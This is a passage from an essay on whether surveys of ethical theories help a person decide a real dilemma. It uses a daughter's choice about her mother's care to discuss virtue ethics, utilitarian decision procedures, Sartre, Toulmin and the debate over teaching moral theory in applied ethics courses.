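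Honesty settles less about where Rosa should live, but it clearly requires Ana to tell her the truth. Ana can't say the stay is only for a few weeks if she expects it to be permanent. She also has to be honest with herself about the home, and about whether she can't cope or would just rather not. Hursthouse (2006) questions herself in this way in *Applying Virtue Ethics to Our Treatment of the Other Animals*, asking whether she can honestly deny that farm animals suffer and whether shrugging it off could be anything but callous. She eventually concedes that she doesn't need meat and just likes it a lot. Ana might get a similarly unwelcome answer about her job, or find that she really can't live without the salary.

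Compassion requires more than not being cruel, as Hursthouse points out in the same essay. Moving Rosa to a clean, safe building wouldn't be cruel, but a compassionate daughter would also notice that her mother hates eating with strangers, and do something about it. Hursthouse also thinks that some conflicts between virtues are only apparent. Compassion may seem to conflict with honesty here because the truth will hurt Rosa, but a person who hesitates over a hurtful truth may need to learn that hiding that sort of truth isn't kind. I think this is one of those cases, because Rosa will find out where she is living soon enough.

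The conflict between loyalty and Ana's limits is harder to resolve. Hursthouse's 1991 paper makes a relevant point about a different case, that of women too exhausted by childbearing or heavy labor to go through with another pregnancy. To do so might be heroic, she says, but "people who do not achieve heroism are not necessarily vicious." By the same reasoning, Ana could be a good daughter without giving up everything for Rosa's care. The comparison holds only if Ana's situation is bad enough, which again depends on facts about her.

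Hursthouse's theory may not pick out one option. She deliberately allows that two virtuous people could face the same choice and act differently. One might take her father off life support and the other leave him on it, and both would be right, provided that neither thinks the other is doing wrong. She also allows for situations in which no action is right, if no virtuous person could have got into them. Perhaps a wiser daughter would have promised never to abandon Rosa, instead of making a promise about where Rosa would live. That seems harsh on Ana, who couldn't have foreseen the stroke, but it shows that applying the theory takes more than asking what a loyal daughter would do.

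The textbook also doesn't cover what Ana would owe Rosa after the decision. *Resolvable Dilemmas*, a chapter of *On Virtue Ethics*, discusses the "remainder" of a dilemma, which is the regret, or the new duty to apologize or make amends, that is left after even a correct choice. Hursthouse complains there that writers on practical cases ask which of two acts is right and rarely mention the remainder. It might have helped Regina, the Italian daughter who cried for a year, to hear that grief like hers needn't mean she chose wrongly.

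Critics object that all this is assertion. One virtue ethicist calls the move loyal, another calls it selfish, and the theory gives no way to decide between them. Hursthouse replies that this would be a fault only if a moral theory had to give guidance that any reasonably clever adolescent could follow. She says that acting well takes wisdom, which comes with experience, and that it would be absurd to ask for advice about one's mother's life support from someone who claimed to have no views about what is worthwhile in life. The writer of a theory survey probably has such views but has to keep them out of the survey.

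I find this convincing about moral theories, but it isn't very comforting for Ana, who may lack the wisdom in question. Hursthouse suggests that people in that position ask someone else. She writes that when she really wants to do the right thing, she asks people she considers kinder, more honest and wiser than she is, but when she wants an excuse, she asks her moral inferiors whether they wouldn't do the same in her shoes.

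### Why a utilitarian might tell Ana not to calculate

A utilitarian could accept every number in the table and still advise Ana not to make one, because a theory can provide a criterion of rightness without providing a decision procedure. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is a method for deciding what to do. Ana should recognize the difference from her work. A dose is right because of what it does in the patient's body, but she doesn't work that out from the chemistry each time. She checks the patient's weight, the other prescriptions and the published limits.

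Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used this distinction to defend act utilitarianism against critics who argued that it must be unacceptable because people run into difficulties or paradoxes when they try to apply it. Bales replied that they were confusing an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. If nobody can calculate the consequences, then calculating them is a bad way to decide, but the act with the best consequences could still be the right one.

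Utilitarians had allowed for other methods long before that. Mill conceded that people generally can't do the calculations, but said experience had given them secondary principles that work well enough. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century British utilitarian, imagined an "archangel" with perfect information and unlimited sympathy who could weigh everyone's preferences directly. He thought ordinary people, whom he called proletarians, do better to follow sound general principles most of the time. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, groups Hare with the American philosopher Peter Railton because both separate the criterion from the procedure. Railton was especially interested in love and friendship. He argued that a person committed to the best results might achieve them by caring about particular people directly, without thinking about the general good, as long as she would change her ways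 if this turned out to do harm.

Adams (1976) makes a related point about motives in *Motive Utilitarianism*. A utilitarian can ask how useful any motive is, including the desire to maximize utility. Many people assume that a perfect utilitarian would have no other desire, but having only that one might not be very useful in a daughter.

There are good utilitarian reasons for Ana to avoid the calculation. Her scores would be guesses, and the verdict would change if her own loss at home were less than 2.4 points instead of 5. She would also be exhausted and badly want Rosa to settle, so she might well inflate the chance to 0.9 without noticing. A rule such as "don't break a serious promise before you have talked to the person you made it to" would protect her from some of these errors. Hooker argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure made up mostly of rules, and this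 rule would be a sensible one to include.

Calculating could also spoil what Ana is trying to protect. The philosopher Michael Stocker gave the example of a man who visits a friend in hospital and tells her that he came because it was his duty, or because he thought it would maximize happiness. She will enjoy the visit less after hearing this. Rosa probably wouldn't like to hear that the daily visits brought the total to 3.6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Simon Keller later noted that the friend would be no happier to hear that the man came because a virtuous agent would have, so virtue ethicists seem to have the same difficulty. Some of them argue that not every version of their theory has it.

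The distinction answers a bad objection to utilitarianism, but it raises a problem for the survey, because Ana asked what to do and a criterion of rightness doesn't have to answer that. Some philosophers think a moral theory ought to guide people's deliberation, and count it against a theory if only an archangel could use it. Others accept a theory that explains what makes acts right and leaves the method of deciding to experience. The textbook doesn't mention this disagreement. It says that a utilitarian "would compare" the effects of Ana's two options, which presents the criterion as if it were the procedure, and it leaves the comparison to her.

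### Readings that get the theory wrong

Some of the usual one-line readings are true but too short to be of much use to Ana, such as "A utilitarian looks at the consequences" and "a virtue ethicist would do what a virtuous person would do." Other readings get the theory wrong.

The claim that a utilitarian would add up everyone's happiness before deciding is true of some utilitarians but false of Mill, Hare and Railton. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is worse because, as Hursthouse notes, it contains two instructions that can conflict. Suppose one plan adds 6 points to Rosa's happiness and takes 1 from Ana's, while another adds 1 to each. The second plan makes more people happy, but a classical utilitarian would choose the first because it produces more total happiness, 5 points against 2.

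Kant's test rules out one maxim on which Ana might move her mother and allows another on which she might ask to, so Rosa doesn't have to stay at home simply because Kant says you must keep your promises. Kant's own severity about lying has probably encouraged the stricter reading, but that reading leaves out Ana's reason for acting. People also sometimes drop the word "merely" from Kant's rule against using others merely as a means. Ana uses the nurses at the care home as a means to her mother's comfort, and Kant has no objection as long as they have agreed to the work and she treats them decently.

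The most common mistake about virtue ethics is to think it concerns only what kind of person to be, and not what to do. Hursthouse tried to correct this in *Normative Virtue Ethics* (1996), but Compost Collective came close to repeating it in its 2025 textbook by conceding that the theory doesn't necessarily help with a specific dilemma. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* reports the objection that the theory has no clear principle except "act as a virtuous person would act given the situation." Hursthouse's rules about honesty, kindness and other virtues are an answer to this objection, even if people will disagree about how to apply them.

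The textbook's paragraph on Ana avoids the worst of these errors. Its utilitarian verdict correctly depends on how Rosa would fare. Its Kantian sentence is the most misleading, because it tests the least flattering maxim Ana could have and omits the possibility of asking Rosa to release her. Its virtue ethics answer recommends loyalty and compassion but omits honesty, which would have led Ana to talk to her mother.

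## When the theories disagree, and when they agree

A textbook author could correct all of these readings and still hear a familiar complaint, that Ana finishes the survey where she began. People often say this out of impatience, but there is an argument behind it:

1. Ana already feels the considerations on each side of her dilemma.
2. The theories divide along the same lines.
3. The survey gives her no reason to prefer one theory to the others.
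4. Without a reason to prefer a theory, the survey gives her no reason to prefer an option.

So Ana has no more reason to choose one option than she had before she read the survey.

The survey can't add a consideration if she already feels them all, and she can't learn from it which should count for more unless it favors a theory. The conclusion is only about reasons for choosing, so she might still understand her dilemma better afterwards, or explain it better to her colleagues.

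### Sartre's student

A famous example of this pessimism comes from Sartre's *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946). During the German occupation, one of his students asked him whether to go to England and join the Free French Forces or stay with his mother and help her to live. The student's elder brother, whom he wanted to avenge, had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother lived alone with him, and he was her one consolation. His father was quarrelling with her and leaned towards collaborating with the Germans.

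He had already thought hard about it. Whatever he did for his mother would certainly help her, but only her. Fighting would serve a whole nation, but he might get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up in an office filling in forms. He also knew that his disappearance or death would drive his mother to despair.

Sartre argued that no doctrine could decide for the student. A Christian should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but that didn't settle whether the neighbour was his mother or his fellow patriot, or which road was harder. Kant's rule was to treat people as ends and never as means. If the student stayed, he would treat his mother as an end but risk treating the people fighting on his behalf as means. If he left to join them, he would treat them as ends but risk treating his mother as a means.

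Sartre's example differs slightly from the argument about Ana, in which one theory favors her promise and another favors her job. Each doctrine in Sartre's example supports both options, so a survey of four such theories would present the student with the same conflict four times.

The student tried going by his feelings instead. If he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her, he would stay. Sartre thought this was circular, because only staying would prove that he loved her that much. He also didn't think an adviser could make the decision for the student. Some priests collaborated with the Germans, some resisted and some waited to see who won, so anyone who chose a priest had more or less chosen the advice. The student had done the same by coming to Sartre, who told him, "You are free, therefore choose."

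The textbook's answer to Ana ends similarly, by telling her that the decision remains hers. Sartre stopped there because he believed that without God there were no values laid down in advance, so the student couldn't discover the right answer and had to invent one. A textbook author who thinks one of the theories may well be true can't give Ana that reason.

### What critics made of Sartre's answer

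In the lecture, Sartre replied to critics who said that on his view it didn't matter what anyone did, nobody could judge anyone else's choice, and choosing was mere caprice. He answered that the student couldn't avoid choosing, because doing nothing would also be a choice. He also denied that it was caprice, since the student was choosing in a real situation and had to take full responsibility for what he did. He compared moral choice to making a work of art. These replies may show that the choice was serious, but they wouldn't have helped the student make it well.

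The philosopher Charles Taylor later objected that the student had a dilemma only because his mother and his country both had claims on him that he hadn't chosen. If he could simply invent his values, he could have ended his misery by deciding that one of those claims didn't count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as expressing Sartre's doubt that reasoning could answer such questions. But it adds that the student had a fairly definite question, so he had probably already reflected on his alternatives, which is an important part of practical reasoning.

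The lecture may be cruder than Sartre's real position. He simplified his views for a popular audience, according to *Sartre, Existentialism and Humanism* (2010), and he later regretted publishing the lecture.

Sartre's use of Kant is also questionable. His version of the rule leaves out the word "merely," and a son who goes off to fight is failing to help his mother, not using her. Kant thought people had some latitude in deciding whom to help and how much, so a Kantian might tell the student that he may do either. That answer is clearer than Sartre allowed, although the student would still have had to choose.

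Sartre also presents only two options, but a young man in occupied Paris might have worked for the resistance and still come home to his mother. And a friend who knew how many volunteers got through Spain could have given him useful information that wasn't in Kant or the Gospels.

### What Ana has missed, and what she already believes

Sartre's student seems to have missed very few considerations on either side, but other people miss more. The textbook mentions the patients who depend on Ana's work, and she may not have thought of them while worrying about her mother. If so, the survey has given her a reason to keep her job, and the argument's conclusion is false in her case. How often theories help people in this way is an empirical question.

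Some readers already have a theory, and a survey may be the quickest way for them to find out what it implies for their decision. The argument applies best to readers like Ana who haven't settled on a theory.

When the theories disagree, a person facing a decision will find it hard to choose between them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, anyone who picks a theory is bound to have trouble defending it against its rivals, and utilitarians and deontologists have been arguing for so long that a person should hesitate before relying on either side. An adviser can't solve the problem by choosing for her. A hospital consultant who settled a case with Kant's categorical imperative would have to explain to the family why the consultant's Kantianism should govern their decision.

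Teachers face the same difficulty. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, there is something wrong, "even dangerous," about courses that present rival arguments without taking sides and then ask students to decide. The worry is that a student with no grounds for choosing will pick whichever argument suits him. But a teacher who tries to settle the debate by giving her own position may only add another opinion to it.

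Ana could look for grounds by testing the theories on cases she is sure about. Suppose she is certain that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Her conviction counts against simple act utilitarianism, and she could apply that result to her mother's case. This is a respectable way to assess a theory, because moral theories develop from convictions like hers, and people can reasonably reject one if they can't accept what it implies after thinking it over.

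But it would take her more than an evening, and even a well-chosen theory might not tell her what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia says it is doubtful that anyone will ever produce a theory that lets people confidently deduce what to do in every case, partly because a theory that reflects morality's complexity will contain conflicts of its own. Ross's theory does, so even if Ana accepted it, she would still have to rely on her own judgment.

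### Where the theories agree about Ana

When Ana has only the textbook's two options, the theories disagree roughly along the lines of her own conflict. They disagree much less when she considers other things she could do.

| What Ana might do | Act utilitarian | Kantian | Virtue ethicist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Rosa that a permanent move is only for a few weeks | Wrong if Rosa would find out and suffer for it | Wrong | Wrong, because it is dishonest |
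| Ask Rosa to release her from the promise | Sensible, since Rosa knows best what she would mind | Permissible | Honest, and loyal to Rosa |
| Cut her hours and pay for a night carer, if she can afford it | Better than resigning or moving Rosa, on the scores used earlier | Permissible, because she keeps her word | Loyal without ruining herself |
| Move Rosa after Rosa has refused | Depends largely on whether Rosa would settle | Unclear | Depends on how close Ana is to collapse |

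Only the last row is a real problem. If Rosa releases Ana, or if Ana can pay someone to cover the nights, Ana may never face it. The textbook mentions neither possibility, and its author had a reason to leave them out, because a case that divides the theories makes a better exercise. Students who meet the theories only in such cases may think the theories disagree more than they do.

### The commissioners who agreed

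People can also agree about cases while disagreeing about theory. In *Equity and Principles*, Toulmin (1982) describes working in the mid-1970s with a US National Commission on the ethics of research on human subjects. Congress had asked its eleven commissioners to recommend when researchers could experiment on people, including vulnerable groups such as young children and prisoners. Five were scientists, and the rest were non-scientists, including lawyers and theologians. Many onlookers expected the commissioners to disagree, and one joked that they would decide matters of eternal principle by six votes to five.

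The commissioners almost always came close to agreement, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. When they disagreed, they knew what they disagreed about, and the scientists never opposed the other commissioners as a group.

They disagreed when they explained their judgments, with Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. They had agreed about the cases, Toulmin wrote, but "apparently, they could not agree why they agreed about it." They were surer of their judgments, for example about the consent researchers needed before working with five-year-olds, than of the principles they offered in support. He concluded that such principles connect a moral judgment to the rest of what a person believes, rather than serve as its foundation.

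He also thought the principles did some harm, because they made the commissioners look more divided than they were. The same could happen to the Cleavers, the imaginary family arguing over a respirator. If Monica read her husband's directive aloud, all the relatives might agree to follow it, but once a textbook has labelled one relative a consequentialist and another a casuist, they seem less likely to agree. Toulmin noticed a similar effect in the American dispute over abortion. He thought people could discuss it calmly when they weighed the different claims at each stage of pregnancy, but reached deadlock when one side asserted an unqualified right to life and the other an unqualified right to choose. People on both sides might reply that they cared about the principle itself.

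This is one man's recollection, in a lecture arguing that people rely too much on principles. The commissioners also agreed on more than he suggests. According to the National Academies, the Commission based its recommendations on the general moral principles set out in its Belmont Report, which were respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A Catholic and a humanist can both accept these. So Toulmin's experience is better evidence against grand theories than against all principles.

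The commissioners may also have agreed because they had so much in common. Toulmin's own history of Roman law makes this plausible. The pontiffs who judged disputes in early Rome didn't have to give reasons, and citizens trusted them because the city was small and shared a tradition about what was fair. As Rome grew and began to rule foreign peoples, its judges came to rely on explicit rules. The commissioners were eleven American professionals working together in the 1970s, so perhaps they too shared a tradition about what was fair.

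The story is also hard to apply to Ana, because the commissioners could usually judge a case once they had compared it with others but lacked a shared explanation for their judgments, while Ana has not reached a judgment yet. On the other hand, the commissioners were making rules for dealings between strangers, where Toulmin thought rules mattered most. He thought discretion mattered far more than strict rules among family and friends. If he was right, Ana would have even less use for general principles than the commissioners did.

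### MacIntyre on applying rules

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used this pattern in a 1984 paper, "Does Applied Ethics Rest on a Mistake?", to question whether applied ethics really means applying moral rules to cases. If it did, he argued, people who disagreed about the rules should also disagree about the cases. But people with very different views of what the rules of morality are can often agree fairly easily about what to do. He concluded that they can't be learning the rules first and only then asking how to apply them.

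MacIntyre went further and held that no rule exists apart from its application. Ana learned what "keep your promises" meant and how to apply it together, through examples. As a child, she was told that she had to go to a party because she had said she would, and that she needn't go if she was ill. On this view, someone who didn't know about such exceptions wouldn't fully know the rule. MacIntyre accepted that this ruled out timeless moral rules, since the ways people apply rules change. Many philosophers would be unwilling to give up timeless rules, and they don't have to, because his argument has a gap.

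People can reach the same conclusion from different premises. The National Academies describe agreement among members of ethics commissions as a possible "overlapping consensus," in which members start from different moral, religious or philosophical views and arrive at the same policy. Similarly, one pharmacist at Ana's work might calculate a dose from a patient's weight and another from body surface area, and for most patients the two doses might be close enough to make no difference. Both pharmacists would still have used a formula, and the choice of formula would matter for the unusual patients, for whom the doses differed widely.

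So agreement about cases doesn't prove that nobody is applying a theory. Toulmin's detail about confidence is stronger evidence, because people who work out their judgments from principles are normally at least as sure of the principles as of the judgments, but the commissioners were less sure of their principles. They seem to have relied little on their theories in reaching their recommendations, although a theory could still be useful for checking a judgment reached in another way.

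### Useful or idle

A survey of ethical theories can seem like wasted effort for Ana whether or not the theories agree about her case. If they agree, she seems not to need the survey, because any one of the theories would do, and common sense might too. If they disagree, she needs a reason to choose between them, which the survey doesn't provide.

Many people in bioethics have come to feel something like this. *Does Ethical Theory Have a Future in Bioethics?* (Beauchamp, 2004) describes the field's marriage to philosophical theory as troubled and calls divorce "conceivable and perhaps likely." Beauchamp, who co-wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, was not opposed to theory. But he saw lawyers, social scientists and health professionals dealing carefully with the field's main problems without finding theory essential. He also thought that no single theory had special authority, that many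 were hard to read, and that general norms left too much undecided. He put most of the blame on the confused way philosophers had tried to connect theory with practice.

Reflective equilibrium is a method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Many philosophers recommend it for practical problems, but Beauchamp went through a book of nineteen essays on it and couldn't find one actual example of its use on such a problem. London's *Independence of Practical Ethics* also describes the relationship between bioethics and theory as precarious, though bioethics had won academic respect partly by showing that it was real philosophy. Theories could still be useful, since a profession can neglect a good tool, particularly if nobody has shown its members how to use it.

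Theories can be useful when everyone agrees but is wrong. Ana's relatives and neighbours might all assume that a daughter should give up her job, though they would never expect a son to. A utilitarian who counts Ana's well-being equally with everyone else's has grounds to object. A reviewer of *The Abuse of Casuistry*, which Toulmin later wrote with Albert Jonsen, similarly complained that people who reason from case to case have often been insensitive to "macro-ethical" questions.

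Agreement among theories can also give Ana a reason to accept their answer when she is unsure. Suppose she has no view on whether she must tell Rosa the truth about the move, and she thinks each of three theories has a 0.7 chance of being right about it. If the theories were independent, the chance that all three are right would be 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance that all three are wrong would be 0.3³, or 0.027. Once she learned that they agree, the chance that they are right would rise from 0.7 to 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93.

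But moral theories aren't independent. Philosophers revise or abandon theories that permit obvious wrongs, which is partly why the remaining theories agree about them. If all three theories only reflect the same conviction, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one theory's conclusion, and the chance stays at 0.7. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. It should be higher for a new kind of case, because philosophers haven't yet adjusted the theories to fit it, but lying to your mother is a familiar one.

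When theories disagree, counting how many support each option is a poor guide, because the result depends on how the author divides them up. Utilitarianism counts once if she lists it as a single theory, but twice if she separates the version based on pleasure from the one based on satisfied preferences. On the scores used earlier, those two versions could favor different options.

It is safer to look for an option that no theory forbids. If Ana can afford the night carer, she keeps her promise and most of her working life, and none of the theories in the table gives her much reason to feel guilty. She can see the advantage of that without knowing which theory is true. But if every theory merely permits two options, she has learned that neither is wrong and still can't tell which is better.

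### If Rosa refuses

So the argument doesn't hold for everyone. A survey can give Ana a reason to choose if she has overlooked something, if she already trusts a theory that gives a clear verdict, or if every theory permits one of her options. Any of these might be true when she first asks for advice.

Suppose instead that Ana can't pay for a night carer and Rosa has refused to release her from the promise. Ana has thought for weeks about the promise, her job and her own limits, and she doesn't trust one theory more than another. The theories now disagree, and the Kantian and the virtue ethicist aren't sure of their own answers. The argument is sound in this case, and the survey gives Ana no reason to move Rosa or to keep her at home. She is also more likely to ask for advice here, because people don't usually need an adviser for choices on which everyone agrees.

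## Using theories to notice and test considerations

Even a theory that can't settle Ana's choice might help her notice something she has missed, or see that one of her reasons is weaker than she thought. People who defend the use of theory in hospitals and classrooms mostly claim only this much. Their critics usually agree that somebody should look for missed considerations and test reasons, but doubt that this requires theories like Kant's or Mill's.

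### Four jobs for theory on an ethics committee

Many hospitals take difficult cases to an ethics committee, most of whose members may have no training in philosophy. In *Four Roles of Ethical Theory in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Magelssen, Pedersen and Førde (2016) accept that such members can analyse a case well, but they think knowing some theory can help a committee notice the moral problem, argue about it, hold a good discussion, and question its assumptions.

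Suppose a committee had discussed Rosa while she was still on the stroke ward. The staff have found her a place in the care home, but her daughter Ana is hesitating, and they want advice because the bed is needed. They think the problem is Ana's guilt. A committee member who has read Kant might notice the real problem by asking what Rosa said when they told her about the home, and learning that nobody has told her.

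A doctor argues that the home is better for Rosa because she is less likely to fall there. Someone who knows that utilitarians disagree about what counts as good could ask what the doctor means by "better." If he means "safer," he still has to show that the safer place is better for Rosa, and she may disagree.

Some theories are about the discussion itself. In discourse ethics, which the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and equal discussion. A chair who took this seriously would invite Ana, and Rosa if she was well enough, and would make sure the night nurse had spoken before the senior doctor summed up.

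A social worker who always argues from outcomes might realise that she has been assuming the promise matters only because it makes Ana feel guilty. She could keep her view, but she would have to explain why the promise doesn't matter in itself.

Newson and McDougall (2016), in *Do We Need Ethical Theory to Achieve Quality Critical Engagement*, reply that theory is useful for these jobs but not necessary. They would rather committees learn general reasoning skills, such as separating facts from values, spotting invalid arguments, clarifying concepts and using thought experiments. They think committees can do the last three jobs as well with these skills as with theory. For example, anyone on Rosa's committee could have asked the doctor what he meant by "better" without knowing any ethical theory.

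They also see two risks. The first is that committees may use a theory superficially, because they have little time and their members often know little philosophy. Magelssen and colleagues admit this danger, but Newson and McDougall complain that they don't say how to avoid it. The second risk is that jargon will distance clinicians from their own moral insights. This is serious because clinicians usually have to carry out the decision and should feel that it is partly theirs. A nurse who says "it feels as if we're tricking her" has made a good point, but she might not offer another if the chair restates it as Kant's formula about treating people as ends.

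A commentary published alongside Newson and McDougall's argues for more theory instead. Drawing on MacIntyre, it suggests that committee members imagine the whole case as a committed follower of Mill would see it, rather than just borrow Mill's idea of autonomy. It also recommends recruiting members from different traditions, since a real follower is better than an imagined one. This might well improve the discussion, but few committees have time to imagine cases this fully.

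*Philosophers in research ethics committees* reports interviews with philosophers who help to review proposed research. Nearly all of them said that their own ethical theory made no difference to the work, and that a utilitarian and a Kantian would do the same things on a committee. One called the work casuistry and said that "one's own position hardly matters." This supports Newson and McDougall, but less strongly than it might seem to. The philosophers may not realise how much their training affects what they notice, and research committees can rely on guidelines that other people have written, such as the Declaration of Helsinki, whereas Ana has none.

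Newson and McDougall concede that noticing the problem is the hardest job to do without theory. They suggest that clinicians could ask for a consultation whenever a plan makes them uneasy or conflicts with their professional morality. But people don't feel uneasy about things they are used to, and nobody on Rosa's ward was uneasy about leaving her out. Theory probably helps most in cases like this. It has helped whole societies in the same way. AAPAE's *Why should moral education involve moral philosophy* points out that philosophers had theories of natural rights long before any law protected people's equal rights. But a discharge form with the line "Has anyone asked the patient?" would have caught the problem on Rosa's ward, even if the nurse filling it in didn't know where the question came from.

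### Theory as a check on bias

Nussbaum (2000), in *Why Practice Needs Ethical Theory*, makes an argument for theory that applies to private life as well. She was replying to the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who denied that people need a systematic theory to resolve conflicts between their values rationally. She thought Williams seemed to imagine that without theory everyone would be as self-critical and alert to distortions in their own experience as he was. Cueni and Queloz (2021), in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, summarize her answer as saying that ordinary life is already full of crude theories and that good theories are needed to drive them out.

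Ana has probably heard some crude moral theories. A cousin tells her that family comes first, and a colleague tells her to put herself first. Neither theory allows exceptions, and neither would hold up under careful discussion. If Ana never looks at a better theory, she may follow whichever of these she heard last.

Nussbaum thought people need theory for three reasons: to recognise distorted practices and bad theories, to correct their own selfish desires and passions, and to put moral ideas into a form that laws and institutions can use. Correcting selfish desires matters most to someone with a decision to make. Marcus, the warehouse manager who knows Dee will lose her job, is afraid of his own manager, which makes "I promised to keep it confidential" sound more convincing than it should. If he had to apply a principle to himself and to everyone else, he might notice that he wouldn't accept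 this excuse from a friend who had let him take out a mortgage.

Cueni and Queloz accept that these needs are real but deny that meeting them takes a whole theory. They argue that the demand for explicit, consistent principles belongs naturally in public life. Officials in a large modern society have power over people who don't know them personally and who therefore need to be able to check that their decisions are reasonable and impartial. Even officials need to be consistent only about cases that actually come up. The US Supreme Court works this way, without a theory that covers every conceivable case. Private individuals have less need for such principles. A person can see that racism is wrong without a theory, and to understand a particular case of it she should look more closely at who is doing what, and why, rather than look for a more general principle.

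They also think that being too systematic does harm in private life. Rosa, for example, might be hurt to learn that Ana visits her on principle. Williams believed that a worthwhile life includes convictions a person can't fully explain, and that making people justify all their convictions would make their experience shallower.

Marcus's case suggests that Cueni and Queloz are right about how much theory people need. The question that corrected his bias, "Would I accept this from a friend?", is partly Kantian, but he could have learned it from his family. Nussbaum is right, though, that people are bad at asking themselves such questions when they might have to give something up as a result. That is a stronger reason to have an adviser who will ask than to read a theory survey, because a biased reader can choose the theory he likes. Nussbaum also didn't want people to rely on theory alone.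 *Literature and Ethical Theory* (Nussbaum, 2003) discusses the view that some novels and plays complement theory by helping readers understand moral perception and emotion.

### Lawlor's case against theories in short courses

A student on a short ethics course is in much the same position as Ana with her textbook, and teachers have argued about this problem for years. The dispute began when Lawlor (2007) argued in *Moral theories in teaching applied ethics* that introductory courses for doctors and other professionals should include very little about theories such as utilitarianism.

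His practical argument is that teachers don't have enough time to teach the theories well. If they explain a theory properly, they will give students more detail than they can absorb. If they simplify it, they will teach a caricature, which students may understand perfectly without learning anything of value. Those students are then likely to dismiss the theory as ridiculous, and perhaps moral philosophy too.

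Lawlor also worried that if a course applies one theory after another to each case, students may conclude that ethics means picking a theory and following it wherever it leads. They may think that a Kantian will say one thing, a consequentialist will say another, and there is no right answer. In a footnote, he imagined a philosopher holding out a deck of cards and saying "pick a theory, any theory."

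Lawlor's deeper argument would apply even if students had unlimited time. Almost everyone agrees that a surgeon may not take a healthy patient's organs, but philosophers disagree widely about the ultimate reason. He cites Brad Hooker's observation that people are surer that they have a pro tanto duty to tell the truth than they are of any theory that would explain it. So a person who tries to find the right theory before answering a practical question has to answer an even harder question first.

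Lawlor compares this to physics. He has nothing against physicists looking for a theory of everything, but a physicist who only wants to understand motion should study motion. It would be foolish to wait for the theory of everything and then derive the laws of motion from it.

The comparison works well for most moral questions, but less well for Ana's. Physicists can do without a theory of everything until two of their good theories conflict, as general relativity and quantum theory do at the centre of a black hole. Ana's problem is a similar conflict, because she understands her promise and her own limits, but not how to weigh one against the other. Sidgwick thought people needed a theory in exactly this kind of case, but they may need one and still not have it. Physicists haven't agreed on what happens inside a black hole, and Ana can't wait as long as they can for an answer.

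Lawlor instead recommends dealing with each issue directly. His model is Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on abortion. Thomson grants, for the sake of argument, that a fetus has a right to life. Then she asks readers to imagine waking up with their kidneys connected to a sick violinist, who will die if disconnected. If it is morally permissible for them to disconnect themselves, a right to life doesn't include a right to everything a person needs to live. Readers can accept or dispute this argument without deciding whether they are utilitarians.

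He conceded that students need to know words like "utilitarianism," if only because they will come across them in their reading, and that his case is weaker for advanced students, who have the time to study a theory properly. He also thought it was better to discuss utilitarian and deontological *considerations* than the corresponding theories. This is very useful for an adviser, because a person can take a consideration seriously without accepting the whole theory. "Your patients would be worse off" is a utilitarian consideration, and Ana can give it weight without accepting that nothing else matters.

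### Benatar's replies and Saunders's compromise

In his reply to Lawlor, *Moral theories may have some role in teaching applied ethics* (2007), David Benatar sympathised with Lawlor's worries but thought Lawlor had overlooked at least two benefits of theory. One is that students who know the theories can spot theoretical assumptions that people often rely on without realising it. His example is the argument that abortion should be legal because otherwise women will have dangerous illegal abortions. A student who has learned about consequentialism can recognise this as an appeal to consequences, and knows that not everyone accepts consequentialism.

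The other benefit is that students can practise reasoning on theories and use the skill later. People hold stronger opinions about practical issues than about theories, so students may be less defensive when they discuss Mill than when they discuss abortion. Benatar also denied that theories would turn students into relativists. He thought students would realise they didn't know enough to choose a theory, and a teacher could explain that disagreement doesn't make every view correct.

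Lawlor (2008), in *Against moral theories*, took these points one at a time. He noted that everyone thinks consequences matter, including Ross, so a student who mentions them needn't be a consequentialist. To find out, the teacher can ask whether consequences are the *only* thing that matters. If the student says yes, the teacher can try some hard cases on him, and if he says no, they can discuss what else matters. Lawlor would also test the abortion argument directly, using a parody by the philosopher David Oderberg, which argues that since amateur contract killings are often bloody and painful, perhaps the state should provide professional ones. The parody shows that the abortion argument works only if abortion isn't itself a serious wrong. Labelling the argument "consequentialist" would not have helped students judge it.

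Lawlor suggested that students start by practising on less heated practical topics rather than on theories. He also wasn't sure that passion was a bad thing, since students may not care about a contradiction in an abstract theory but have to think when two beliefs they care about conflict.

He was least impressed by Benatar's answer on relativism. He imagined students who could report what a consequentialist and a deontologist would conclude, and then declared themselves unqualified to go further. The textbook's answer to Ana ended in much the same way.

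In *Teaching moral theories is an option* (2009), Benatar replied that he had never said teaching theories was the *only* way to get these benefits, so the existence of other ways couldn't refute him. He was right about the logic, but if a simple question brings the same benefits as a lesson on consequentialism, and the lesson also risks teaching a caricature, a teacher with an hour to spare should ask the question. The dispute therefore depends on how common and how harmful the caricatures are, and neither side offered data on that.

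Saunders (2010), in *How to teach moral theories in applied ethics*, tried to shift the debate from whether to teach theories to how to teach them. He blamed most of the problems Lawlor raised on courses that begin with the theories and treat them uncritically. He argued that if a class started with practical cases, or with what a good moral theory ought to achieve, and compared theories only later, students would learn the theories without mistaking them for the whole of ethics. Like Pecorino and O'Sullivan, he feared that students would switch theories to suit themselves.

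*Teaching, Application and Theory* (2010), a post on a BMJ journal's blog, agrees about the problem but not the proposed solution. It argues that starting from cases can simply let people vent. It also argues that medical students won't build a unified theory in a few tutorials, because that takes whole careers, most of which end in trivial advances. It recommends using cases to teach the structure of a good argument, since Mill and Kant argued by the same basic rules.

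Some teachers leave theory until later for more ordinary reasons. In *What (else) do Students Want from Medical Ethics?* (Blog of the APA, 2024), a philosopher describes planning a first medical ethics class. The philosopher considered the standard approach, which starts with theory and then covers arguments for and against abortion, euthanasia and so on, but decided against it and talked to friends and family who worked in healthcare.

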